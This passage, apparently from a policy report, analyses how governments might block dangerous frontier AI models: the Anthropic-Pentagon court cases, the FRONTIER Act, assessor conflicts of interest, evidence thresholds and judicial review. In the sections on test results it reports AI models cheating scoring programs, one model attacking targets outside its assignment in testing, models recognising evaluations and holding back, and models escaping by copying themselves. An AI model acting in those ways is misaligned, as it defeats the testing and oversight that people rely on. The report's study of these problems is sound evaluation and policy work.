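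Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for Michael's main technical claim. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and no one had contradicted this. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before use, and there was no explanation in the record of why those tests would miss a hidden fault. By the end of the case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

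Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do, but a weaker one for the much broader ban on contractors.

A federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the department's worry when it considered a second designation, which the department had made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority read that law as depending on what a supplier does, not on its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing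 that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
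| Retaliation for speech | Found | Claim rejected |
| Practical effect | Struck down the designation and the wider ban on contractors | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defense work |
| Latest step | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; the government opposed it on 18 November |

The table's history of the Washington case comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government's reply comes from Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they make a rehearing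 plausible.

Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public under both designations, so neither was a block. But the California record shows how weak a risk assessment can be when the assessor is also a party to the dispute, and the Washington ruling suggests that courts will not always correct the problem. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complained in its petition that the majority had excused the department's procedural failures because a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that is right, a favorable report from an outside assessor might not have changed it either.

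The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't have prevented the designation. Its ban on using other legal tools covers only actions the government takes because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Pentagon said it was worried about the reliability of its own systems.

### Could the assessor decide instead?

Congress might try to keep politics out of blocking decisions by making a private assessor's finding binding, so that no official could order or refuse a block. The Constitution limits Congress's power to do this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives agree on maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the law gave private parties power over companies whose interests might conflict with their own.

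Private bodies may still help a government agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a program that collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates how much the program will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the companies' contributions. Challengers argued that the commission approved whatever it received, but the Court ruled the arrangement lawful because the nonprofit only advised and the commission made the final decision.

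The FRONTIER Act's referral system looks safe under both rulings, because the Secretary can reject an IVO's finding. A law that automatically took Lantern off the market when Calder objected would be much more vulnerable, especially if Calder had ties to one of Northwick's competitors.

One option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency act only after a finding of significant danger. This option is probably safer because a private assessor could prevent a block but not impose one. In 1939 the Supreme Court accepted a tobacco law that took effect in a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it.

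An official will therefore almost certainly make the final decision, so assessors can't avoid government influence by making it themselves. Congress could still protect assessors' income and licenses from the official, and require her to publish her reasons when she rejects a finding.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Calder could state in its report that 40 percent of its revenue came from a department in dispute with Northwick, even if the contracts themselves were classified. The Secretary or a judge could then read Calder's reasoning more skeptically. But Calder would still expect to lose $1.6 million by clearing Lantern.

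An assessor should step aside if a government customer has a dispute with the developer or wants to buy the model, but only if that customer's contracts exceed a minimum share of the assessor's revenue. The field is so small that, without this threshold, a department could get rid of a strict assessor by giving it a small contract. Assessors should also be able to turn down government work without penalty.

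A revenue cap would reduce the conflict in every case. If no agency could provide more than 10 percent of an assessor's revenue, Calder could keep about $1.3 million of defense work alongside its $12 million of other work. The expected loss from displeasing the department would fall from $1.6 million to about $270,000, less than the $500,000 at stake with Northwick. But Calder would give up $6.7 million of defense work and might lose the cyber specialists who do it, and they may be the people best able to judge an attack on a water utility.

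Separate funding, such as a levy on developers that an independent board distributes, would let assessors survive without defense contracts. It would not help if Calder took the levy money and kept its contracts, so the funding has to come with a cap or a ban on those contracts. The board's members would also need fixed terms, or the government could put pressure on them instead.

A second assessor without government contracts is probably the best safeguard when an agency has a strong interest in the result. Northwick might pay this assessor, who would then have the opposite bias. But if two assessors with opposite incentives both found Lantern too dangerous, their agreement would be more convincing than either finding alone. If they disagreed, the Secretary would have to explain which one she believed.

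The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order another assessment, but officials who want a particular answer are unlikely to ask for a second opinion, so Northwick should have the right to demand one. Another team could repeat Calder's tests without exposing the public, because the tests took three weeks and a provisional order keeps Lantern off the market for 45 days.

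## How much evidence should a block require?

Fairly weak evidence can justify a short block against an enormous danger, but a long block, or one against a harm barely large enough for the law to cover, needs much stronger evidence. None of the main laws or proposals specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before an official may act. They use words such as "material", "significant" and "serious" instead. Simple arithmetic can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but its inputs are test results, which depend on how the tester ran the tests and counted the outcomes.

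### The legal tests, word by word

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may block a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Neither definition sets a minimum probability. "Imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because it applies to the risk rather than the disaster. If Lantern could help someone attack a water utility at any time in the next five years, the risk is arguably present today. Northwick would answer that Congress must have meant the word to exclude something, and a judge might agree.

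The IVOs' separate test weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, and an IVO must refer a model to the Secretary only if the model fails that test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary's test doesn't mention benefits. Suppose Lantern brings $3 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The benefits exceed the expected harm of $1 billion a year, so an IVO could pass Lantern, but the Secretary could still block it. Congress should require the Secretary to address the benefits, at least before a final order, because a block removes them along with the risk.

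The bill doesn't define the "adequate evidence" that the Secretary must show at a hearing on a provisional order. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, and define it as "information sufficient to support the reasonable belief" that something happened. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington compared this standard to probable cause for an arrest. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, so it might well read the phrase the same way.

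The procurement rules set a stricter standard for barring a contractor for years, requiring proof that the misconduct more likely happened than not. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require stronger evidence for a final order than for a provisional one. A final order needs a written finding, as Rep. Trahan's office explains in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but the bill sets no standard of proof for the order or any of its renewals.

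Anthropic's AEGIS draft uses the phrase "imminent enumerated risk", according to CNA. "Enumerated" refers to the draft's three listed causes. Some critics thought the draft put too high a burden of proof on the Commerce Department. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that he wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard" but accepted that the power to block models would be useless if the standard were too high. Mowshowitz quotes the full reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

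Cimino compared the draft to the way courts handle urgent dangers at work. Under American workplace safety law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. This definition is about timing, so if a judge read the AEGIS draft the same way, Lantern might stay on sale because nobody could show that an attack was close. The second half of the definition would suit AI better, since it would let a judge act whenever the normal process might take too long.

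Mowshowitz rejects the comparison. He argues that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake about a frontier model could be impossible to undo, so officials should take the model down first and argue afterwards. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says a weaker emergency power might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. A demanding standard of proof protects against both abuse and honest error, though it doesn't distinguish between them.

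The EU's AI Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk. "Serious" refers to how grave the concern is, and "substantiated" means that evidence must support it. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Commission could therefore act against some harms that are too small to be covered by either American text.

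Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the AEGIS draft would ignore fraud carried out with AI. The FRONTIER Act would go a little further by covering theft by deception if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and the losses exceed $1 billion in one incident. Neither would cover a person who used Lantern to write fraudulent letters.

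Mowshowitz points out that the Hugging Face breach did not come near $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. The breach is still relevant because both American texts concern what a model might do next, and a small escape can be good evidence that the same model could cause a large disaster.

The Senate negotiators considered putting the burden of proof on the developer. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, the Commerce Secretary would be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". OpenAI's June proposal also never defines "severe risk". The Institute for Security and Technology compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition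 of a reportable incident.

| Test | How likely? | How much harm? | How soon? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, block by the Secretary | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Present or impending" | "Adequate" at a hearing on a provisional order; no standard for a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO's assessment | Any probability, weighed against benefits | The same | No requirement | The IVO's judgment |
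| AEGIS draft | "Foreseeable" | The same | "Imminent" | Enough to persuade a judge |
| Anthropic's framework | "Significant" | "Catastrophic" | No requirement | The developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation |
| AI Act, request to reduce a risk | No figure | Systemic, at the level of the whole Union | No requirement | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation |

### What has to be proved

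American law has a series of increasingly demanding standards of evidence. Police may stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion but need probable cause to arrest him. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to prove her claim by a **preponderance of the evidence**, meaning it is more likely true than not. To end a parent's rights permanently, a state needs clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Only the preponderance standard has an agreed number, which is anything above 50 percent. "Adequate evidence" probably belongs near probable cause. Europe has no matching series of standards, but "serious and substantiated concern" sounds similar in strength.

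These standards apply to the claim that a risk exists, not to the claim that a disaster will happen. An inspector who finds one bullet in a six-chamber revolver can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that pulling the trigger carries a one-in-six risk. An assessor could similarly be almost certain that Lantern carries a 1 percent risk. Northwick would not refute her by showing that a catastrophe was unlikely, because that is consistent with a 1 percent risk.

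### Precaution in the European courts

European officials can rely on the **precautionary principle**, which allows them to act against a danger before scientists have settled how serious it is. The EU's treaties mention it only for environmental policy, but the courts have applied it to health and safety as well.

The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to speed up growth. In 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned this use because it feared that bacteria would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance to people. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued and lost in 2002. The court ruled that officials may act before a danger is fully apparent, but not on a purely hypothetical risk that no scientific evidence supports.

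The same ruling also allows officials to reject their experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. If the Commission restricted Lantern after independent experts had cleared it, the Commission would have to give technical reasons for disagreeing with them. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly require the Secretary to respond to an assessor who disagreed.

Officials who restrict a product as a precaution must still consider the drawbacks of doing so. In 2018 the same court annulled most of the EU's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide suspected of harming bees, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of restricting it.

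No court has yet applied these rulings to a block under the AI Act, though judges would probably draw on them. The rulings would help the Commission if it had a worrying but incomplete test result, but much less if it had only a hypothetical account of how Lantern might escape.

Critics of precaution object that a block can also create dangers. Utilities, for example, might be using Lantern to find and repair the weaknesses that worry the assessor. A good rule has to account for the risks of blocking a model as well as the risks of allowing it.

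### When a block is worth its cost

Let *H* be the harm if the disaster happens, *C* the cost of the block and *p* the probability that the block would prevent the disaster. Without a block, the public can expect to lose *p* × *H* that it could have saved. With one, it pays *C*. The block is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose blocking Lantern would cost $200 million. That figure should include customers' disruption and the loss of a defensive tool, but not all of Northwick's lost sales, since some customers would buy from a competitor. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, *p* must exceed 20 percent to justify a block. If it would cost $100 billion, 0.2 percent is enough. The same evidence could therefore be too weak to justify a block for a disaster at the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but far more than enough for one a hundred times larger.

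American judges know this comparison from accident cases. In a 1947 dispute over a barge that had broken loose and sunk, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. This test could help define the "reasonable" steps that the Senate negotiators left undefined.

The rule can conflict with the usual standards of proof. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that real attackers could repeat Lantern's attack outside the laboratory and, if they could, a 2 percent chance of a preventable $100 billion disaster. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.8 percent, four times what the rule requires. But under a preponderance standard, the Secretary would have to prove that the attack would more likely than not work outside the laboratory, and a 40 percent chance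 falls short. Applying that standard to provisional orders would therefore prevent some clearly worthwhile blocks.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula puts a dollar value on deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing 50 would be worth about $650 million. At that value, a $200 million block to prevent 50 deaths would require about a 31 percent probability that they would otherwise occur. Many people would reject trading lives for money this way, especially if those who died had never used the model or profited from it. The formula also leaves out that Northwick and its customers would bear most of the cost of a block, while strangers who drink the water would bear most of the risk.

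One reason to block early is that a mistaken block is easier to reverse than some disasters. Northwick could put Lantern back on sale next month, but nobody could restore control over a model that had copied itself across the internet. A temporary block also gives assessors time to learn more, a benefit the formula leaves out.

The formula's other omissions favor restraint. A weakly supported order can lead developers to hide bad results and make it easier for the next official to stop a company she dislikes. The formula will also justify a block on almost any evidence if the claimed harm is large enough. Someone could assert a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 quadrillion, about nine years of the world's output. The expected loss would be $1 billion, five times the cost of the block, even if the probability was made up. The European courts' rule against acting on hypothetical risks is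 a useful limit here.

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute raises a more basic objection in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). He argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly endless range of inputs in ways that even its developer can't predict. On this view, nobody can estimate *p*, so a certificate of safety would only create false confidence.

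An official doesn't need an exact figure, though. If *H* is $100 billion, she only has to decide whether *p* is above or below one in 500. When all the serious estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, the uncertainty doesn't affect her decision. The objection is strong when one expert says one in 10,000 and another says one in 20, because she can't use the formula to decide whom to believe.

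Lyons would rely on companies' self-restraint and on lawsuits after harm occurs. Over time, those lawsuits would show which uses are dangerous. This could work well for frequent, moderate harms, but the first lawsuit over a rare catastrophe would come after the disaster, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 percent of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. Among 10,000 models, the test would flag 180 of the 200 dangerous ones and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only about 27 percent of the 670 flagged models would be dangerous.

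Now a second team tests every flagged model with an equally accurate and fully independent method. The second team flags 162 of the 180 dangerous models but only about 25 of the 490 safe ones. About 87 percent of the models that fail both tests are dangerous.

The second flag is worth this much only if the two tests fail for different reasons. A second team that borrowed the first assessor's simulated water utility, for example, would have repeated the network-setting mistake that Northwick caught. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from a flaw that the second team copies. The second team would flag all 245 of those models again, along with about 12 of the other 245 false alarms, and only 39 percent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous.

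| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged once | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Flagged again by a fully independent test | 162 | About 25 | 87% |
| Flagged again by a test that shares half the errors | 162 | About 257 | 39% |
| Flagged once, then cleared by a fully independent test | 18 | About 465 | 4% |

Besides using the same software, assessors may have read the same papers, hired from the same companies or accepted the same assumption about how attackers behave. A second team that repeats the first test exactly can't show that the test measured the right thing. The Secretary should therefore prefer a test with a different simulation, or a review of real attacks, to a repeat of the first test.

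A flag that is probably false can still justify a provisional order. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster during the order's 45 days, and a safe model has none. After one flag, the model has a 27 percent chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm from leaving it on the market is about $270 million, which exceeds the $200 million cost of the block. If an independent second test clears the model, the expected harm falls to about $37 million and the Secretary should let the model back on the market. If the second test also flags it, the expected harm rises to about $870 million.

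The 2 percent is the least certain number in this example, because nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and the share may grow as models improve. If it were 20 percent, a single flag would be right 82 percent of the time. An assessor who assumes that new models are no more likely to be dangerous than old ones could therefore dismiss correct flags as false alarms.

### Results that depend on the tester's choices

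Real tests rarely produce a simple yes-or-no result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. An official who wanted to block any model above a certain time horizon might have blocked or allowed Sol, depending on which figure she used.

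In any such test, the tester must decide how to count attempts in which the model gets the right score by exploiting the scoring program. Suppose Lantern makes 100 attempts at a task, completing 45 properly, cheating in 15 and failing in 40. Its success rate is 60 percent if the tester counts cheating as success, 45 percent if she counts it as failure and 53 percent if she leaves out the 15 attempts. Each choice is defensible for some purpose. Someone who wants to know whether Lantern can do useful work should count cheating as failure, while someone who fears that it will get around restrictions should probably treat the cheating itself as a warning.

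Test results also depend partly on chance. Lantern's two successes in 20 attacks on the water utility suggest a success rate of 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 32 percent. The two successes prove that the attack is possible, but 20 attempts are far too few to establish how often it works.

Tests with people are even less precise. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. Four people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

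A developer could cite that result as evidence that its model gave no dangerous help. An assessor could reply that the AI group did better in four of the five tasks. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is strong evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out a substantial increase in risk, and it provides little evidence about a 2026 model or a user with a biology degree.

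UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the test setup matters. The institute tested a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by compromising software they depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026.

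These figures are a good reason to worry about anyone running Astra without safeguards, including OpenAI's own staff. They don't show how often the customer version would do the same, because its safeguards might stop it. The institute could have tested that by repeating the runs with the safeguards on. The published result could support an order restricting internal use, but an order taking Astra away from customers would also need results from runs with the safeguards on.

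### Models that recognize tests

A dangerous model that recognizes a test may hold back and pass. A safe model may also fail a test it recognizes, for example by attacking a water utility it believes is simulated because it expects no one to get hurt. Astra's unrequested attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it thought the simulation was real.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

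Assessors can make tests more realistic, or compare runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which existing lie detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially those that the transcript alone didn't reveal.

Test recognition also makes a second opinion less valuable. If Lantern recognizes both teams' simulations, two clean results are little better than one. Records of how Lantern behaves in real use are a useful check because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. Northwick has such records from its own engineers, and an assessor should ask for them before clearing it.

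### When other models can do the same

The probability in the cost rule is the chance that the block would prevent the disaster. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that attackers will use Lantern to cause $10 billion in damage. If blocking Lantern would still leave a 9 percent chance that they cause the same damage with a competitor's model, the block reduces the risk by only one percentage point. The expected saving is $100 million, half the cost of the block. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much risk a block would prevent.

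The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a developer can defend a model by showing that other models offer similar help. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Northwick could therefore defend Lantern by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival chatbot. For weapons, however, the bill covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and Northwick could argue that help from a free chatbot is public. Congress should clarify which reading it intends.

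There are good reasons not to let developers excuse themselves by pointing to each other. If Lantern is safe to sell because a rival's model is just as dangerous, and the rival can say the same about Lantern, no one can block either model. An official who has good evidence of a shared danger should consider restricting all the models that have it, as Anthropic's framework suggests in its option of equal treatment. That would have greater drawbacks than blocking Lantern alone but would also prevent much more of the harm. If anyone can already download the equivalent model, an order may achieve very little.

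The assessor should run the same attack on several other models before a final order. Each test needs to use the same tools, number of attempts and safeguards, or the comparison will mostly measure differences in setup.

### Asking for more as a block continues

A provisional order should require a reasonable belief in the danger, based on at least one real result. The assessor should report both the favorable and the unfavorable counts and explain how a laboratory success could become a disaster. The Secretary should then estimate the harm and the cost, even if only as ranges. "Adequate evidence" is about the right standard for this first step, as long as it excludes pure speculation.

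A final order should require a preponderance of the evidence on the facts that testing can settle, such as what the model can do, whether its safeguards work and whether other models offer the same help. By then the Secretary has had up to 45 days to get a second test by a different method. She shouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because that would make blocks impossible in the cases where the harm would be greatest.

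Clear and convincing evidence would be too high a standard for a 90-day order, because the best tests available often can't meet it. The standard becomes more reasonable after several renewals. A developer that has kept a model off the market for a year has lost a year of sales, and the assessors have had time to find out whether they were right. If they still have only two successes in 20 attempts, the Secretary should let Lantern go back on sale.

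## How can a contested finding be reviewed?

Under the FRONTIER Act, Northwick could dispute a provisional order at a hearing before the Secretary of Commerce or someone she chose, but might wait about 40 days to reach a judge. The judge would then check the Secretary's reasoning and largely accept her view of the danger. In Europe, a developer could sue sooner but would rarely get a measure suspended during the case. Neither system has a good way to challenge an official who receives a warning and does nothing.

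The American rules described here come from the FRONTIER Act's July text. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Lori Trahan had published a summary of her revised version but not the full text.

### Before an order

When an IVO reports an ordinary shortcoming, Northwick has 14 days to respond, and the IVO then has seven days to assess the response. By day 30, Northwick must send the Under Secretary for AI Security a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion.

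Under the US House of Representatives' bill, Northwick has to describe its fixes but has no formal way to argue that the finding is wrong, so this exchange isn't an appeal. It could still put its objections in the letter, and a conscientious IVO would read them. But the bill doesn't require an IVO to share a draft, and Lantern's assessor dropped a false success from its count because Northwick had seen one.

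A fresh assessment would be a better check on the facts. The Under Secretary may order one to "reproduce or validate" a finding, and could either require Northwick to obtain it or instruct a licensed IVO to do the work. The Secretary does not have to wait for the result before issuing an order.

An urgent referral to the Secretary doesn't have to wait for this exchange to finish, and the bill doesn't require the IVO to send Northwick a copy. Northwick might first hear of the referral when the Secretary gives notice of an order, or when the order arrives.

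### Forty days without a court

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, and both sides use all the time they have for the hearing.

| Day | Date | What happens | Can a court review the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The order takes effect | No |
| 10 | 11 March | Northwick asks for a hearing on the last possible day | No |
| 40 | 10 April | The Secretary rules against Northwick on her last possible day and issues a final order | Yes, once Northwick sues |
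| 45 | 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order | Yes |
| 50 | 20 April | If Northwick sued on day 40, the court must have set a schedule | Yes |
| 130 | 9 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Yes |

Northwick could shorten the wait by about a week by asking for the hearing on the first day. It could also skip the hearing. The Secretary could then issue a final order as soon as the ten days had passed, which would allow Northwick to go to court, but she could also wait until day 45.

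There is a more serious gap if the Secretary never issues a final order. The US district court in Washington, D.C., which has exclusive jurisdiction, can review a provisional order only after a final one follows. She could therefore keep Lantern off the market for several weeks on weak evidence, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. Congress is generally free to write such rules. National Law Review, discussing a recent immigration case, warns that companies often assume they can challenge any significant agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act, although Congress can exempt decisions from ordinary review.

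The bill makes a narrow exception for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. If Northwick claimed that the Secretary had issued this order to punish it for criticizing the president, it would be challenging her conduct, which the exception doesn't clearly cover. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar constitutional claims altogether, so a court would probably hear Northwick's claim eventually, though it might make the company wait for a final order first.

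Anthropic had no such wait in its dispute with the Pentagon. It argued that the supply-chain designation was doing it immediate and irreparable harm, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and Judge Lin paused the designation about three weeks after Defense Secretary Hegseth formalized it. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* notes that the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's restrictions in the parallel case. The FRONTIER Act would prevent such conflicting rulings by sending every case to Washington, but all developers would then depend on the outlook of one appeals court.

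The bill would let a developer sue at once if officials used another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have gone to court the morning after the Fable 5 order and asked a judge to stop it, provided it could show that officials had acted because of such a risk.

### What the judge would decide

The judge would mainly ask whether the final order was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained that test in 1983, when it rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect a difference of opinion among experts.

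Suppose Northwick shows at the hearing that Lantern's two remaining successes also depended on an unusual network setting. If the Secretary doesn't mention this in her final order, the judge should set the order aside. If she answers that a survey found the same setting at 40 utilities, the judge should uphold the order, even if he finds Northwick's engineers more convincing.

In another 1983 case, about nuclear waste storage, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress gives such decisions to agencies because they have specialists, and a judge who reweighed the expert evidence might only replace an informed guess with an uninformed one. This reasoning is weaker if the Secretary has ignored her own specialists, because the court then has little expertise to defer to.

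Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to the agency. A judge would therefore decide whether "imminent" covers an attack that might come at any time in the next five years. Northwick might do better arguing about the meaning of that word than about test results.

A national emergency doesn't guarantee that judges will defer to an agency's expertise either, though LeClercq (2022), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration*, describes a common assumption that they will. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the Biden administration's rule on vaccination and masks at work. The majority objected that Congress had not authorized the rule, but did not dispute the medical science. On the same day, the Court allowed a vaccination rule for health workers, which it found Congress had authorized.

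The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for restricting models, including a process for appealing or narrowing an order, partly to give courts a clear standard to enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could check whether the Secretary had applied her published methods, but would have much less to check her finding against if she had published none.

Even a strong case might not get Lantern back on sale quickly. Judges can usually pause a government action if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The bill, however, lets a court pause a final order only if the court "determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, the bill would not let a judge who thought Northwick would probably win pause the order until he was sure. Northwick couldn't safely ignore the order and argue its case later, because it cannot contest the order's validity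 when the government sues to enforce it.

A successful challenge might not change the final outcome, because the usual remedy is to send the decision back to the agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

Each renewal counts as a new final order, so Northwick could sue again every 90 days, but it would get no new hearing before the Secretary. The order could also lapse before the appeal ended, and the government might then argue that there was nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for short-lived orders that officials could repeat. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department "reserves the right to reevaluate" its position on Fable 5, and a reservation like that would help a developer persuade a court to continue the case.

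### Why the hearing officer matters

Since the court will mostly accept the Secretary's facts, the hearing is Northwick's only real chance to contest them. The bill helps Northwick there by placing the burden of proof on the Secretary and requiring her to hand over all the information she relied on.

She does not have to hand over evidence she disregarded. If CAISI had repeated the water-utility attack and Lantern had failed every time, Northwick might never learn of it. Congress should require her to disclose contrary results as well.

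The bill doesn't require the hearing officer to be independent or to know anything about AI, so the Secretary could appoint the official who drafted the order. Many agencies use administrative law judges for formal hearings, and federal law bars the staff who investigated a case from supervising the judge who hears it. A similar rule in the bill would cost almost nothing and wouldn't slow an emergency order, because the hearing comes afterwards.

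The hearing is also only for the developer, so Northwick's customers could lose a tool they depend on without having any right to take part. They might be able to sue over a final order, as Legion LegalTech did over Fable 5, but they would have to show that the law protects interests like theirs.

### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a judge first, so Northwick would get a neutral decision-maker at the start. The judge would weigh the evidence herself and could appoint her own technical expert if the two sides' experts disagreed. An appeals court would normally respect her findings. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft in November, so procedural details may change.

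Review causes delay, which matters more as the possible disaster gets larger. Suppose one test has flagged 100 models, 27 of which are dangerous. Assume, as before, that a 45-day block costs $200 million and that a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in that time.

If all 100 models stay on the market while a judge takes ten days to decide, the 27 dangerous ones cause $6 billion of expected harm. The wait also avoids $4.4 billion in blocking costs, so its net cost is about $1.6 billion. Each safe model she then clears saves $156 million, the cost of blocking it for the other 35 days. Clearing ten of the 73 safe models makes up for the delay, as long as she clears none of the dangerous ones.

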